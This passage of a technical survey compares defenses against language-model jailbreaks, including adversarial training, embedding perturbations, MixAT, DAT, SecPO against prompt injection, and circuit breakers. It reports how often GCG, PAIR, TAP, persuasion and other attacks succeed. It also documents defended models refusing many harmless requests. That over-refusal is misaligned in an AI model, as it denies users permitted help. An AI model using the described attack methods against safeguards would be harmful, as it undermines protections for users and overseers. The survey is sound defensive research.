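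The 68.7% and 15% results don't directly contradict each other, because one is for TAP-Transfer and the other is for TAP, and only TAP adapts its prompts to R2D2. But this difference in method doesn't resolve the conflict, because Mazeika and colleagues also ran TAP and measured 76.5%.

PAIR's settings differed too. HarmBench replaced the closed models that PAIR normally uses, including the one that scores each attempt, with the open model Mixtral. *MIXAT* also used Mixtral to write the prompts but used GPT-4o to score them, and ran 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each. This version succeeded on 97.5% of behaviors with undefended Zephyr, compared with 70% for HarmBench's version on its standard behaviors, so it was not weak in general. GPT-4o may have guided the search less well against R2D2 in particular, but no experiment has tested this.

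The small sample of behaviors isn't enough to explain the difference either. If PAIR succeeded on 57.5% of behaviors, a random 40 would give about 23 successes, and 95% of such samples would give between 17 and 29. *MIXAT* recorded three successes. However, it used the first 40 behaviors in a list, which aren't a random sample and may be unusually hard for PAIR.

Repeated runs of the same attack can also differ widely. In three runs of PAIR against a model trained in embedding space, *MIXAT* recorded success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% on the same 40 behaviors. Results varied much less for models that were very robust or very weak. The study doesn't report repeated runs for R2D2, but if its true vulnerability is moderate, a single run could have greatly underestimated it.

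The last row of the table is the strongest reason to distrust the low scores. It comes from the same study and model, with requests from the harmful part of XSTest. R2D2 refused all 40 requests when they were asked plainly, yet PAIR succeeded on 35 and TAP on 25. Zou, Phan and colleagues' results also agree closely with HarmBench's, although the two papers aren't fully independent because three researchers worked on both.

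The exact cause of the two low scores is unknown, but most of the evidence indicates that PAIR and TAP still succeed against R2D2 on about half of requests or more. The low scores therefore shouldn't count as evidence that training on gibberish attacks also protects against fluent ones. PAP succeeds against R2D2 more consistently, on 65% of the HarmBench behaviors and 55% of the XSTest requests.

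The success rates of PAIR and TAP against PAP-AT come from the same test set-up, so they might also be too low. A second set of results for PAP-AT on Zephyr gave 32.5% for PAIR instead of 15%, and 10% for TAP instead of 5%. But on the XSTest requests that revealed R2D2's weakness, PAIR succeeded against PAP-AT on one of 40 and TAP on none. Training on persuasive prompts therefore seems to protect Zephyr against PAIR and TAP, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

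### Over-refusal and cost

R2D2 was robust, but it also refused many harmless requests. Zou, Phan and colleagues found that it refused 10.6% of 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, while Mistral 7B Instruct refused 2%. *MIXAT* found that R2D2 answered only 34% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while undefended Zephyr answered 99% and PAP-AT 94%.

Xhonneux and colleagues explain how earlier tests could miss this problem. Chat models expect each message in a fixed format called a chat template. Researchers had used the template when testing safety but left it out when testing general ability, which no real service would do. With the template on, R2D2 often refused harmless requests. The team's test set contains 40 harmless requests, such as to tell a story, phrased in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues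 conclude that R2D2 had overfitted to the grammar of its harmful training data, so its refusals depended partly on how a request was phrased. *MIXAT* later found that R2D2 answered 30% of the 40 requests and PAP-AT answered 97.5%.

This further weakens the case that training against suffixes also protects against persuasion, because some of the drop in PAP's success on R2D2 may reflect a model that refuses more prompts of every kind. Even though R2D2 refused two-thirds of the harmless XSTest prompts, persuasion still succeeded on 65% of harmful behaviors.

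Models trained with PAP-AT usually refused fewer harmless prompts, but the rate varied by model. Qwen2.5-32B answered 92% of XSTest's harmless prompts, though the defense barely worked on that model, and Qwen2.5-14B answered only 72%. XSTest's prompts are short and direct, so they don't test whether persuasion training makes a model refuse honest users who give reasons for a request.

PAP-AT and R2D2 both lowered the quality of ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, the test of general helpfulness, *MIXAT* scored Zephyr at 61 out of 100, PAP-AT at 54 and R2D2 at 50. The size of R2D2's loss depends on the comparison. Mazeika and colleagues scored R2D2 at 6.0 out of 10 and Mistral 7B Instruct at 6.5, while Zou, Phan and colleagues scored them at 6.0 and 7.6.

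Persuasion training is much cheaper because its prompts don't require a search. *MIXAT* estimates that training a 7B model costs about $9 with PAP-AT and $192 with R2D2. Most of R2D2's cost comes from running GCG during training. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 takes 299 times as much computation as their own method, which attacks the model's embeddings instead of searching for tokens.

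## Adversarial training in embedding space and on mixed prompts

Most of the computation used to train R2D2 against GCG suffixes went into searching for those suffixes. Developers can avoid this search by leaving the text unchanged and perturbing its embeddings, the numbers into which the model converts it. The training then contains neither gibberish nor persuasion. Later methods add readable prompts to the training and perturb their embeddings too.

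### Perturbing vectors instead of searching for text

A language model first replaces each token of a prompt with a vector, called its embedding. The vocabulary supplies a fixed list of these vectors, so a text attack has to jump from one to another. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced, the simulated attacker can instead move each vector a short distance in any direction. Let *E*(*x*) be the vectors of a harmful request *x*, let *t* be a harmful opening, and let δ<sub>*i*</sub> be the change to the *i*-th vector. The attacker looks for

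$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\,\le\,\rho}\; \log p_\theta\big(t \mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

where ρ limits the size of each change. For Zephyr, the limit was 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. Gradients show directly how to adjust a vector, so ten small steps are enough. The perturbed vectors usually match no token, which means that nobody could type the resulting "prompt".

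CAT then trains the model to refuse the perturbed request. With *r* as the refusal and (*q*, *a*) as an ordinary question and its answer, the quantity to minimize is

$$-\log p_\theta\big(r \mid E(x)+\delta^{*}\big) + \log p_\theta\big(t \mid E(x)+\delta^{*}\big) - \log p_\theta(a \mid q)$$

These are R2D2's three aims, but the middle term has a different form here. It falls without limit as the probability of *t* approaches zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues added a cut-off to keep training from lowering it too far. They also tried R2D2's form of the term but found no setting that left the model both robust and useful.

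Each attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. A training update on Mistral 7B took 3.2 seconds, while R2D2's took 26 minutes, although R2D2 used batches four times as large. A variant called CAPO compares the trained model with its original version, so it doesn't need ordinary chat data.

Two checks suggest that the perturbations matter. Gemma, a small Google model, gained no robustness when the team trained it with CAPO's loss but without perturbations. Across several versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under GCG, though the reported p-value implies a comparison of only four models.

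Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the same kind of change to the hidden states that the model's layers compute. An early version by Stephen Casper and colleagues did not target any particular harmful output, but a later one by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues did. A related method, Refusal Feature Adversarial Training, removes features linked to refusal from the model's activations during training.

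### Attacks that keep the request and attacks that rewrite it

*MIXAT* gives results for CAT on six models, using the same 40 HarmBench behaviors and attacks as its tests of R2D2 and PAP-AT, the model trained on persuasive prompts. The table averages the success rates over the six models:

| Attack | What happens to the request | No defense | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Stays intact, with a gibberish suffix | 68% | 16% |
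| Handwritten templates | Stays intact inside a role-play text | 97% | 8% |
| AutoDAN (the genetic version) | Stays intact inside a readable text | 60% | 2% |
| PAP | Rewritten | 66% | 35% |
| TAP | Rewritten | 73% | 51% |
| PAIR | Rewritten | 86% | 70% |

CAT protected well against every attack that leaves the request's own words in the prompt, including two fluent attacks. It protected much less against attacks that rewrite the request. This fits how CAT trains, because each training example stays close to a plain request. The share of plain requests that the models answered fell from 41% to 1%. A rewrite uses different words in a different order, which puts it far outside the distance that training allows.

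The contrast is sharpest on Llama3-8B. CAT cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%. PAP's fell from 45% to 30%, a drop within the margin of error of about 21 points.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that whether their own models refused a request depended on its phrasing, as it did for R2D2. The models refused commands but answered the same requests, harmful or harmless, when they were phrased as polite questions.

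LAT did better against rewrites on one model, the Llama3-8B version that LAT's developers released. On that model, GCG never succeeded, TAP succeeded on 10% of behaviors, PAIR on 20% and PAP on 22.5%. But when the *MIXAT* team retrained the model with the public code, GCG succeeded on 17.5% and PAIR on 37.5%. On Zephyr, the team could lower PAIR's success rate to 27.5% only with a model that answered 38% of XSTest's harmless prompts and whose accuracy on easy science questions had dropped from 81% to 32%. Most of the evidence that LAT protects against persuasion therefore comes from a single released model.

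### Conflicting results for PAIR

Other teams found that CAT works much better against PAIR: Hu and colleagues, who proposed the distinction between model-specific and data-specific prompts, and Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*.

| Study | Model | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MIXAT* | Llama3-8B | 67.5% | 70% |
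| Hu and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 30% | 13% |
| *MIXAT* | Llama3.1-8B | 77.5% | 75% |
| Fu and Wang | Llama3.1-8B | 41.8% | 5% |

Hu and colleagues used a weaker attack. Their version of PAIR held one conversation of 20 rounds for each behavior, while *MIXAT*'s held 20 conversations of three rounds, for up to 60 prompts. They also used a different attacking model, a different judge and 100 behaviors from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. These differences can explain why PAIR succeeded less often on their undefended model, but not why CAT more than halved its success in their study and had no effect in *MIXAT*. With 100 behaviors, the margin of error on the 17-point drop is about 11 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

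The training also differed. Hu and colleagues removed CAT's cut-offs, replaced its chat-data term with one that keeps ordinary answers close to the original model's, and limited the perturbations only by setting the number of steps to 20. Perturbations that can move further from the plain request might cover more rewrites. It is equally possible that CAT stops a weak version of PAIR more easily than a strong one. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time.

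Fu and Wang's figure may also be low because they averaged over five tries per prompt and because their version of CAT badly damaged the models' ordinary answers. Against an older reference model, Llama3.1-8B's answers won 86% of comparisons before CAT and 46% afterwards, while Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%. Declines that large suggest that the models refused or mishandled many ordinary instructions, so part of the drop in PAIR's success rate may have little to do with recognizing a reworded request.

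CAT did help against PAIR on Zephyr. When *MIXAT* repeated its less compute-intensive attacks on 240 behaviors, CAT lowered PAIR's success rate from 90% to 21%, TAP's from 88% to 38% and PAP's from 77% to 38%. But Zephyr had almost no refusal training, so much of the reduction may come from a basic tendency to refuse, which PAP-AT also gave it. CAT reduced GCG's success in all the studies, but its effect on PAIR ranged from nothing to a large reduction, depending on the model and the set-up.

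### Perturbing persuasive rewrites

MixAT, the defense that *MIXAT* proposes, starts the perturbations from persuasive rewrites of a request. Let 𝓡(*x*) be the set of rewrites of *x* that use PAP's 40 techniques, and let *x* + δ stand for *x* with perturbed embeddings. MixAT draws its attacks from

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho\,\}$$

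A variant called DualAT includes both kinds of attack but never combines them:

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{DualAT}}(x) = \mathcal{R}(x)\;\cup\;\{\,x+\delta \;:\; \lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho\,\}$$

By default, MixAT perturbs rewrites in about half of its training batches and plain requests in the rest. DualAT alternates between unperturbed rewrites and perturbed plain requests in the same proportions.

The team also trained versions of Zephyr on only one kind of example, which separates the effect of the text from the effect of the perturbations:

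| Attack | Perturbed plain requests | Unperturbed rewrites (PAP-AT) | Perturbed rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 12.5% | 55% | 2.5% |
| Handwritten templates | 2.5% | 57.5% | 10% |
| PAP | 47.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| TAP | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| PAIR | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| At least one attack | 75% | 77.5% | 12.5% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 46% | 94% | 94% |

The last two columns use the same kind of text. Perturbing the text's embeddings during training cut GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%, although the training contained no suffixes, and the model answered as many harmless prompts as before. Training on persuasion hardly transferred to gibberish unless the embeddings were perturbed.

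*MIXAT* offers a partial explanation. It compares attack prompts for one harmful request by the direction of their embeddings. The perturbed persuasive prompt was the least similar to the plain request, and closer to the GCG prompts. If this holds in general, perturbed rewrites cover more of the space where attacks lie, but one request is not enough to show that it does.

Zephyr is also the model on which transfer is easiest to get, so results on other models carry more weight. These are for MixAT's default version:

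| Model | GCG, PAP-AT and MixAT | PAIR, PAP-AT and MixAT | At least one attack, MixAT | Harmless XSTest prompts answered, undefended and MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 55%, 12.5% | 15%, 0% | 15% | 99%, 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 50%, 40% | 65%, 25% | 52.5% | 99%, 55% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55%, 5% | 22.5%, 10% | 12.5% | 94%, 59% |
| Llama3-8B | 52.5%, 22.5% | 22.5%, 2.5% | 25% | 98%, 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.5%, 5% | 50%, 7.5% | 15% | 99%, 40% |
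| Qwen2.5-32B | 80%, 7.5% | 92.5%, 2.5% | 7.5% | 99%, 47% |

Training on persuasion alone had barely changed GCG's success rate on the four models that already refused most plain requests. MixAT reduced it to between 5% and 22.5% on those models. After MixAT, PAP succeeded on at most 7.5% of behaviors on any of the six models. The paper's abstract reports a worst-case success rate below 20%, but that holds for only four of the six. Mistral is the clear exception, since GCG still succeeded on 40% of behaviors, about as often as after CAT.

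For Zephyr, the worst-case rate is 12.5% in the paper's text but 15% in its main table, a difference of one behavior out of 40. The lower figure probably leaves out handwritten templates, since a second table without them reports 12.5% for what appears to be the same run. Repeating the attacks gave 17.5% and 15%. On the larger set of 240, which the team tested without GCG or templates, at least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of behaviors under MixAT and 56.2% under CAT.

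These results also depend on compressing the models' weights to four bits each. Training and testing Zephyr without compression raised the worst-case rate from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT and from 67.5% to 90% for CAT.

### DualAT, added suffixes and costs

DualAT's worst-case rates were 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama3-8B, compared with MixAT's 15% and 25%. With 40 behaviors, either difference could be due to chance. Better evidence comes from Zephyr models trained with shares of rewrites ranging from 10% to 90%. MixAT had the lower worst-case rate at eight of the nine settings and averaged 14%, compared with DualAT's 38%. Perturbing persuasive rewrites therefore seems to help more than training on perturbations and rewrites separately.

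A third version starts 10% of its perturbations from gibberish GCG suffixes, 45% from persuasive rewrites and 45% from plain requests. This lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5% on all three models tested, and the worst-case rate from 15% to 7.5% on Zephyr, from 25% to 15% on Llama3-8B and from 15% to 5% on Qwen2.5-14B. Success rates for PAP, TAP and PAIR stayed within five points of plain MixAT's, so the added suffixes didn't weaken the defense against persuasion.

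The suffixes make this version expensive to train, even though the search for them runs for only 100 steps instead of the 500 used in testing. They raised the estimated training cost from about $11 to $80 for Zephyr and from $30 to $243 for Qwen2.5-14B. Plain MixAT cost less than CAT's $20 because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760.

Adversarial training has to update its attacks as the model changes. When the team instead generated all the attacks against the original Llama3-8B, the worst-case attack success rate rose from 25% to 55%. PAIR's success rate rose from 2.5% to 30% and GCG's from 22.5% to 40%.

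MixAT's main drawback for users is over-refusal. Llama3-8B answered 98% of XSTest's harmless prompts before MixAT training and 40% afterwards, compared with 48% after CAT. MixAT also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 73 to 56 out of 100. As with R2D2, some of the trained model's resistance to persuasion may come from refusing more prompts of every kind.

But robustness doesn't seem to require this much refusal. The team trained Zephyr with MixAT three times, changing only the random seed. The resulting models answered 88%, 74% and 63% of harmless prompts, but all had a worst-case attack success rate of 12.5%. The version trained only on perturbed rewrites answered 94% of harmless prompts. The team has no explanation for why the seeds differed, and it did not repeat the experiment on models with stronger refusal training.

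### Natural prompts from a diffusion model

Hu and colleagues argue that CAT and MixAT neglect one of two sources of error. Let *q̃* be the distribution of prompts and harmful replies in natural language, and let ℓ(*x*, *y*; θ) be the model's loss under the worst permitted perturbation of prompt *x*, where *y* is the harmful reply. Ideally, a developer would minimize the average of this loss over all of *q̃*:

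$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big], \qquad \ell(x,y;\theta) = \max_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

Developers have only a limited set of prompts. Coverage error arises when that set misses parts of natural language, such as requests in the past tense. Worst-case error arises when the search around a prompt fails to find the most damaging perturbation. CAT searches well around each prompt but starts from at most a few hundred similar requests.

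Distributional adversarial training (DAT) addresses coverage error by generating more starting prompts. As in the group's transfer tests, the prompts come from a diffusion language model, which learns the joint distribution of prompts and replies and can therefore generate a prompt for a given reply. For each harmful behavior in HarmBench's training set, the team fixed a compliant reply and sampled 1,000 prompts that might have led to it. They kept the 16 that worked best on the model being trained, for 1,600 in total.

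DAT then applies CAT's perturbations to these prompts. Let *p*<sub>diff</sub> be the diffusion model's distribution and *r* a refusal. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The last term penalizes the model for drifting from its original answers to ordinary prompts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

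A theorem describes how well the diffusion model can stand in for natural language. Let *R*<sub>diff</sub> be the same risk as *R*<sub>pop</sub>, but with prompts drawn from the diffusion model. Suppose that the loss always lies between −*M* and *M*, and that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. Then

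$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

For each reply, the average of a function bounded by *M* differs between two distributions by at most 2*M* times their total variation distance. Averaging over replies proves the result. With *M* = 5 and ε = 0.1, for example, the two risks differ by at most 1.

The theorem depends mainly on its assumption about ε, which Hu and colleagues do not measure. The two risks can never differ by more than 2*M* regardless of ε, so the theorem gives no information when ε is close to 1. It also covers prompts drawn directly from the diffusion model, while training uses only the 16 most effective of every 1,000. The theorem therefore supports the general idea but does not guarantee anything about the trained model.

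### What natural prompts protect against

The evaluation uses 100 JailbreakBench behaviors and counts an attack as successful if any of its attempts works. Besides GCG and PAIR, it includes best-of-N jailbreaking with 1,000 randomly altered copies of each request, and an attack with 1,024 natural prompts from a diffusion model. These are the results on Llama3-8B:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Natural prompts | At least one | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
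|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Natural prompts, unperturbed | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Training on natural prompts alone lowered the natural-prompt attack's success rate to 23% but left best-of-N at 88%. CAT lowered best-of-N to 0% but left the natural-prompt attack at 88%. Combining the two methods kept nearly all of both benefits, with success rates of 32% for the natural-prompt attack and 0% for best-of-N. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT lowered the worst-case rate to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT and 75% for MixAT with suffixes.

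On Llama3-8B, DAT answered as many harmless prompts as CAT, so its advantage didn't come from refusing more. These figures can't be compared with those in *MIXAT*, because the undefended model answered 66% of harmless prompts in DAT's evaluation and 98% in *MIXAT*'s.

Natural prompts are different from persuasive ones. The diffusion model generates prompts that could plausibly come before a harmful reply, and such a prompt may be a plain request in unfamiliar words. The method does not require an argument, an appeal to authority or an emotional story. Hu and colleagues did not test PAP or TAP. The closest attack to persuasion in their evaluation was PAIR, which succeeded on 8% of behaviors under DAT and 3% under MixAT with suffixes. The five-point difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that training on natural prompts protects better against persuasion than training on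 persuasive rewrites.

DAT also has an advantage on the natural-prompt attack because the same sampling method produced its training data. The attack's large budget makes small weaknesses look serious. With 1,024 prompts per behavior and equal, independent chances of success, a 0.2% success rate per prompt would be enough to produce CAT's 88%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT failed against natural prompts because it relies on model-specific attacks such as GCG. This explanation fits the method poorly, because only 10% of the perturbations in the tested version start from suffixes, while 45% start from persuasive rewrites, which nobody optimized against a particular model. MixAT may instead have failed because the persuasive rewrites are too uniform in style to cover natural language.

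The choice of training prompts mattered more than their number. The natural-prompt attack succeeded on 54% of behaviors after training on the single most effective prompt for each behavior, and on 22% after training on the 16 most effective. (The main results give 32% for a model likewise trained on the 16 most effective.) The attack succeeded on 61% after training on the 16 least effective prompts, so one good example protected at least as well as 16 poor ones.

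### A theory of CAT that covers suffixes

CAT never trains on a suffix, yet it protects well against them. Fu and Wang try to explain this with a simplified model, a transformer without the usual nonlinear steps. Its task is to solve a regression problem from *N* worked examples in the prompt. The attacker may change the last *K* examples by up to η each, which stands in for a suffix of length *K*. Developers train the model on examples whose embeddings an attacker has moved by up to ρ. The loss *R* under the suffix attack then satisfies

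$$R \le O\!\left(\frac{(1+K\eta^{2}/N^{2})\,\sum_i \sigma_i^{4}}{\sigma_{\min}^{4}+\rho^{4}}\right) + O(1)$$

The σ<sub>*i*</sub> are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions, and σ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest of them. Training with larger perturbations increases the denominator and so lowers the bound. Robustness in embedding space can therefore make a model robust to changes in the input itself.

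The proof covers only suffix-like attacks, not those that rewrite the whole prompt, as PAIR does. It also applies to a simplified training objective, and a falling upper bound doesn't prove that the true loss falls too.

The formula suggests that very large and very small singular values both make the bound worse. Fu and Wang therefore propose ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values to CAT's loss. The results on six models were mixed. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% under CAT to 15.6%, and PAIR's fell from 13.4% to 4.6%. On Vicuna, the model's answers improved, winning 65% of comparisons instead of 37%, but PAIR's success rate rose from 7.8% to 16%.

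The experiment can't show that the penalty caused these changes, because ER-CAT also weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1, while CAT used 0.5. A lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty, neither robustness nor usefulness followed a clear trend. They suspect that the training algorithm's automatic rescaling hides the effect.

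### Giving more weight to difficult examples

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over their training examples, so a few attacks that still work can disappear among many that don't. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which keeps the same attacks but gives more weight to those with a high loss. In place of the average loss 𝓛, it minimizes

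$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda c + (\lambda+\kappa)\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\mathcal{L}/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]\Big\}$$

Each example receives a weight proportional to exp(𝓛/(λ + κ)), where 𝓛 is its loss and κ keeps the calculation stable. The constant *c* limits how unequal the weights can be. Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, their weights are 45% and 55%, which is close to equal weighting. If λ + κ is 1, the weights are 12% and 88%, and training concentrates on the harder example.

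WARDEN helped most where many attacks still succeeded against the original method. On Mistral trained with CAPO, it lowered GCG's success rate from 55% to 27.5% and that of handwritten jailbreaks from 29% to 7.5%, with little change in how often the model answered harmless requests. On Llama3-8B trained with MixAT, GCG's success rate fell from 12.5% to 5%, a difference of three behaviors out of 40. On Zephyr trained with CAPO, however, the same version of WARDEN cut the average attack success rate from 23% to 12% but also reduced the share of simple harmless requests the model answered from 97.5% to 47.5%.

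Zhang and colleagues tested plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAP, PAIR or TAP. CAT already does well against the four tested attacks because they keep the request's wording, so the results don't show how WARDEN affects robustness to persuasive attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving difficult training examples more weight does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

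### Training against prompt injection

Embedding attacks don't help with every kind of adversarial training. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tried them while training models against prompt injection and found them faster than searching for text but not effective. A model has to ignore an injection because of where it appears, not because it is harmful, so this result doesn't mean that CAT is ineffective against jailbreaks.

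The team trained on fluent injections instead. A version of PAIR made 240 attempts to hijack the current model for each training example, and training used the most successful attempt. The method also changes the loss. Let *x* be the clean prompt, *x*′ the same prompt with an injection, *y*<sub>w</sub> a reply that ignores the injection and *y*<sub>l</sub> one that obeys it. With *p*<sub>0</sub> as the undefended model, σ as the logistic function and β as a scaling constant, the loss is

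$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x')}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The standard version of this loss has *x*′ in the denominators as well. That ties the trained model to the undefended model's behavior under attack, which training should remove. SecPO instead ties it to the undefended model's behavior on clean prompts.

The baseline was Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defense trained on injections from a fixed template. On Llama3.1-8B, a genetic search that uses a language model to write injections succeeded in 89% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 12% against SecPO. The success rate fell from 85% to 12% for TAP, and from 95% to 7% for an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. None of these attacks appeared in training, and average scores on six tests of ordinary ability did not drop. Both the stronger training attacks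 and the new loss contributed to the improvement.

The training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, but other developers can reuse the injections it produced. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on them and got similar protection, with TAP at 12.5%. Training on prepared attacks therefore worked well here, although it had weakened MixAT.

All three test attacks produce readable text, so these results mainly show transfer from one fluent attack to others. Chen and colleagues also report improved robustness to GCG, which would be transfer from fluent training to gibberish attacks. They leave gradient-based attacks out of their main tests because they assume an attacker can't see the model's weights and because perplexity filters can easily catch unreadable text.

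## Circuit breakers

Adversarial training works best against prompts that resemble its training data. Zou, Phan and colleagues designed circuit breakers to avoid this limitation by training on harmful replies instead of attacks. A gibberish suffix and a persuasive story look nothing alike, but if both lead a model to write the same harmful instructions, its internal states may be similar as it writes them. Training that disrupts those states should then stop both attacks, as well as attacks not yet invented.

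A model writes its reply one token at a time, so an attack has to keep working until the reply is complete. A defense that acts on the model's internal states can intervene at every token, whereas a prompt filter acts only once. Developers also need examples only of the outputs they want to prevent, not of every prompt that might produce them.

The argument assumes that a model's internal states when it writes a harmful reply don't depend on the prompt. If a prompt gets the model to write harmful text while its internal states resemble those for harmless text, the defense may not trigger.

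### Representation rerouting

The main version of the method, representation rerouting, starts from two copies of a model. One copy stays frozen, and the other receives a small set of trainable weights. Training uses two datasets:

- The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful replies, all written by a model without safety restrictions. The team removed examples that closely matched HarmBench's standard behaviors.
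- The retain set contains ordinary conversations and the prompts from XSTest. For Llama 3, which already refuses many requests, the team added examples of refusals.

Llama 3's refusal training also causes a problem for the first dataset. When the model reads a harmful request, it may enter the states that lead to a refusal instead of those that lead to harmful text. The team therefore included harmful replies without the requests that produced them.

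At each step, both copies read the same text, and the training compares their states at layers 10 and 20. Let *h* be a state of the frozen copy and *h*′ the matching state of the trained copy. For a text *x*<sub>c</sub> from the circuit breaker set and a text *x*<sub>r</sub> from the retain set, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_c),\,h'(x_c))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

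The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

| Cosine between old and new state | Angle | Rerouting loss | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.8 | Pushes the new state further away |
| 0 | 90° | 0 | None |
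| −0.3 | 107° | 0 | None |

The two copies begin with identical states, so the cosine starts at 1. Training lowers it only until the states are perpendicular. The later layers should then be unable to use the new states to continue the harmful text. The retain loss keeps the model's states on ordinary text close to the originals.

The balance between the two losses changes during training. At step *t* of *T*, the total is

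$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

For Llama 3, α was 10 and *T* was 150. The weight of the rerouting loss therefore fell from 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the weight of the retain loss rose from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

A model with circuit breakers can still refuse in the normal way. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) sent five plain harmful requests to a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. The model politely refused four, and the circuit breakers made it answer the fifth with a string of repeated words and symbols.

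The timing of this disruption can vary. When Zou and colleagues gave the defended Mistral model the opening words of a harmful reply, its states diverged from the original model's while it was still reading those words. When they disguised the spelling of the key word, the states still diverged, but only after the model began to write.

### Results on gibberish and fluent attacks

The original tests, from 2024, used HarmBench requests and two small open models. The prefilling attack supplies the first words of the model's reply.

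| Attack | Mistral-7B, before and after | Llama-3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| AutoDAN (the genetic version) | 93.4% → 0% | 3.7% → 0% |
| Handwritten templates | 77.4% → 6.8% | 8.3% → 0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8% → 17.5% | 17.4% → 2.1% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |

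Circuit breakers reduced the success of both gibberish and fluent attacks, although the training included neither. On Mistral, GCG's success rate fell by 87%, TAP-Transfer's by 80% and PAIR's by 66%. In the same tests, PAIR and TAP-Transfer still succeeded on more than half of requests to R2D2, the model trained on suffixes.

Readability alone can't explain why PAIR and TAP-Transfer kept more of their success on Mistral than GCG did, because AutoDAN and handwritten templates are also readable and did worse than GCG. As with continuous adversarial training (CAT), the attacks that kept the most success rewrite the request. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the tokens of the request as well as the reply, so part of the protection may come from recognizing familiar requests.

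The same paper introduced Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling internal states. None of the text attacks succeeded against it, and its MT-Bench score rose from 8.05 to 8.21. The average success rate over all ten test settings, including attacks on the model's internals, fell from 38.1% to 0.8%. Because Cygnet combines several methods, its results don't show how much the circuit breakers contributed.

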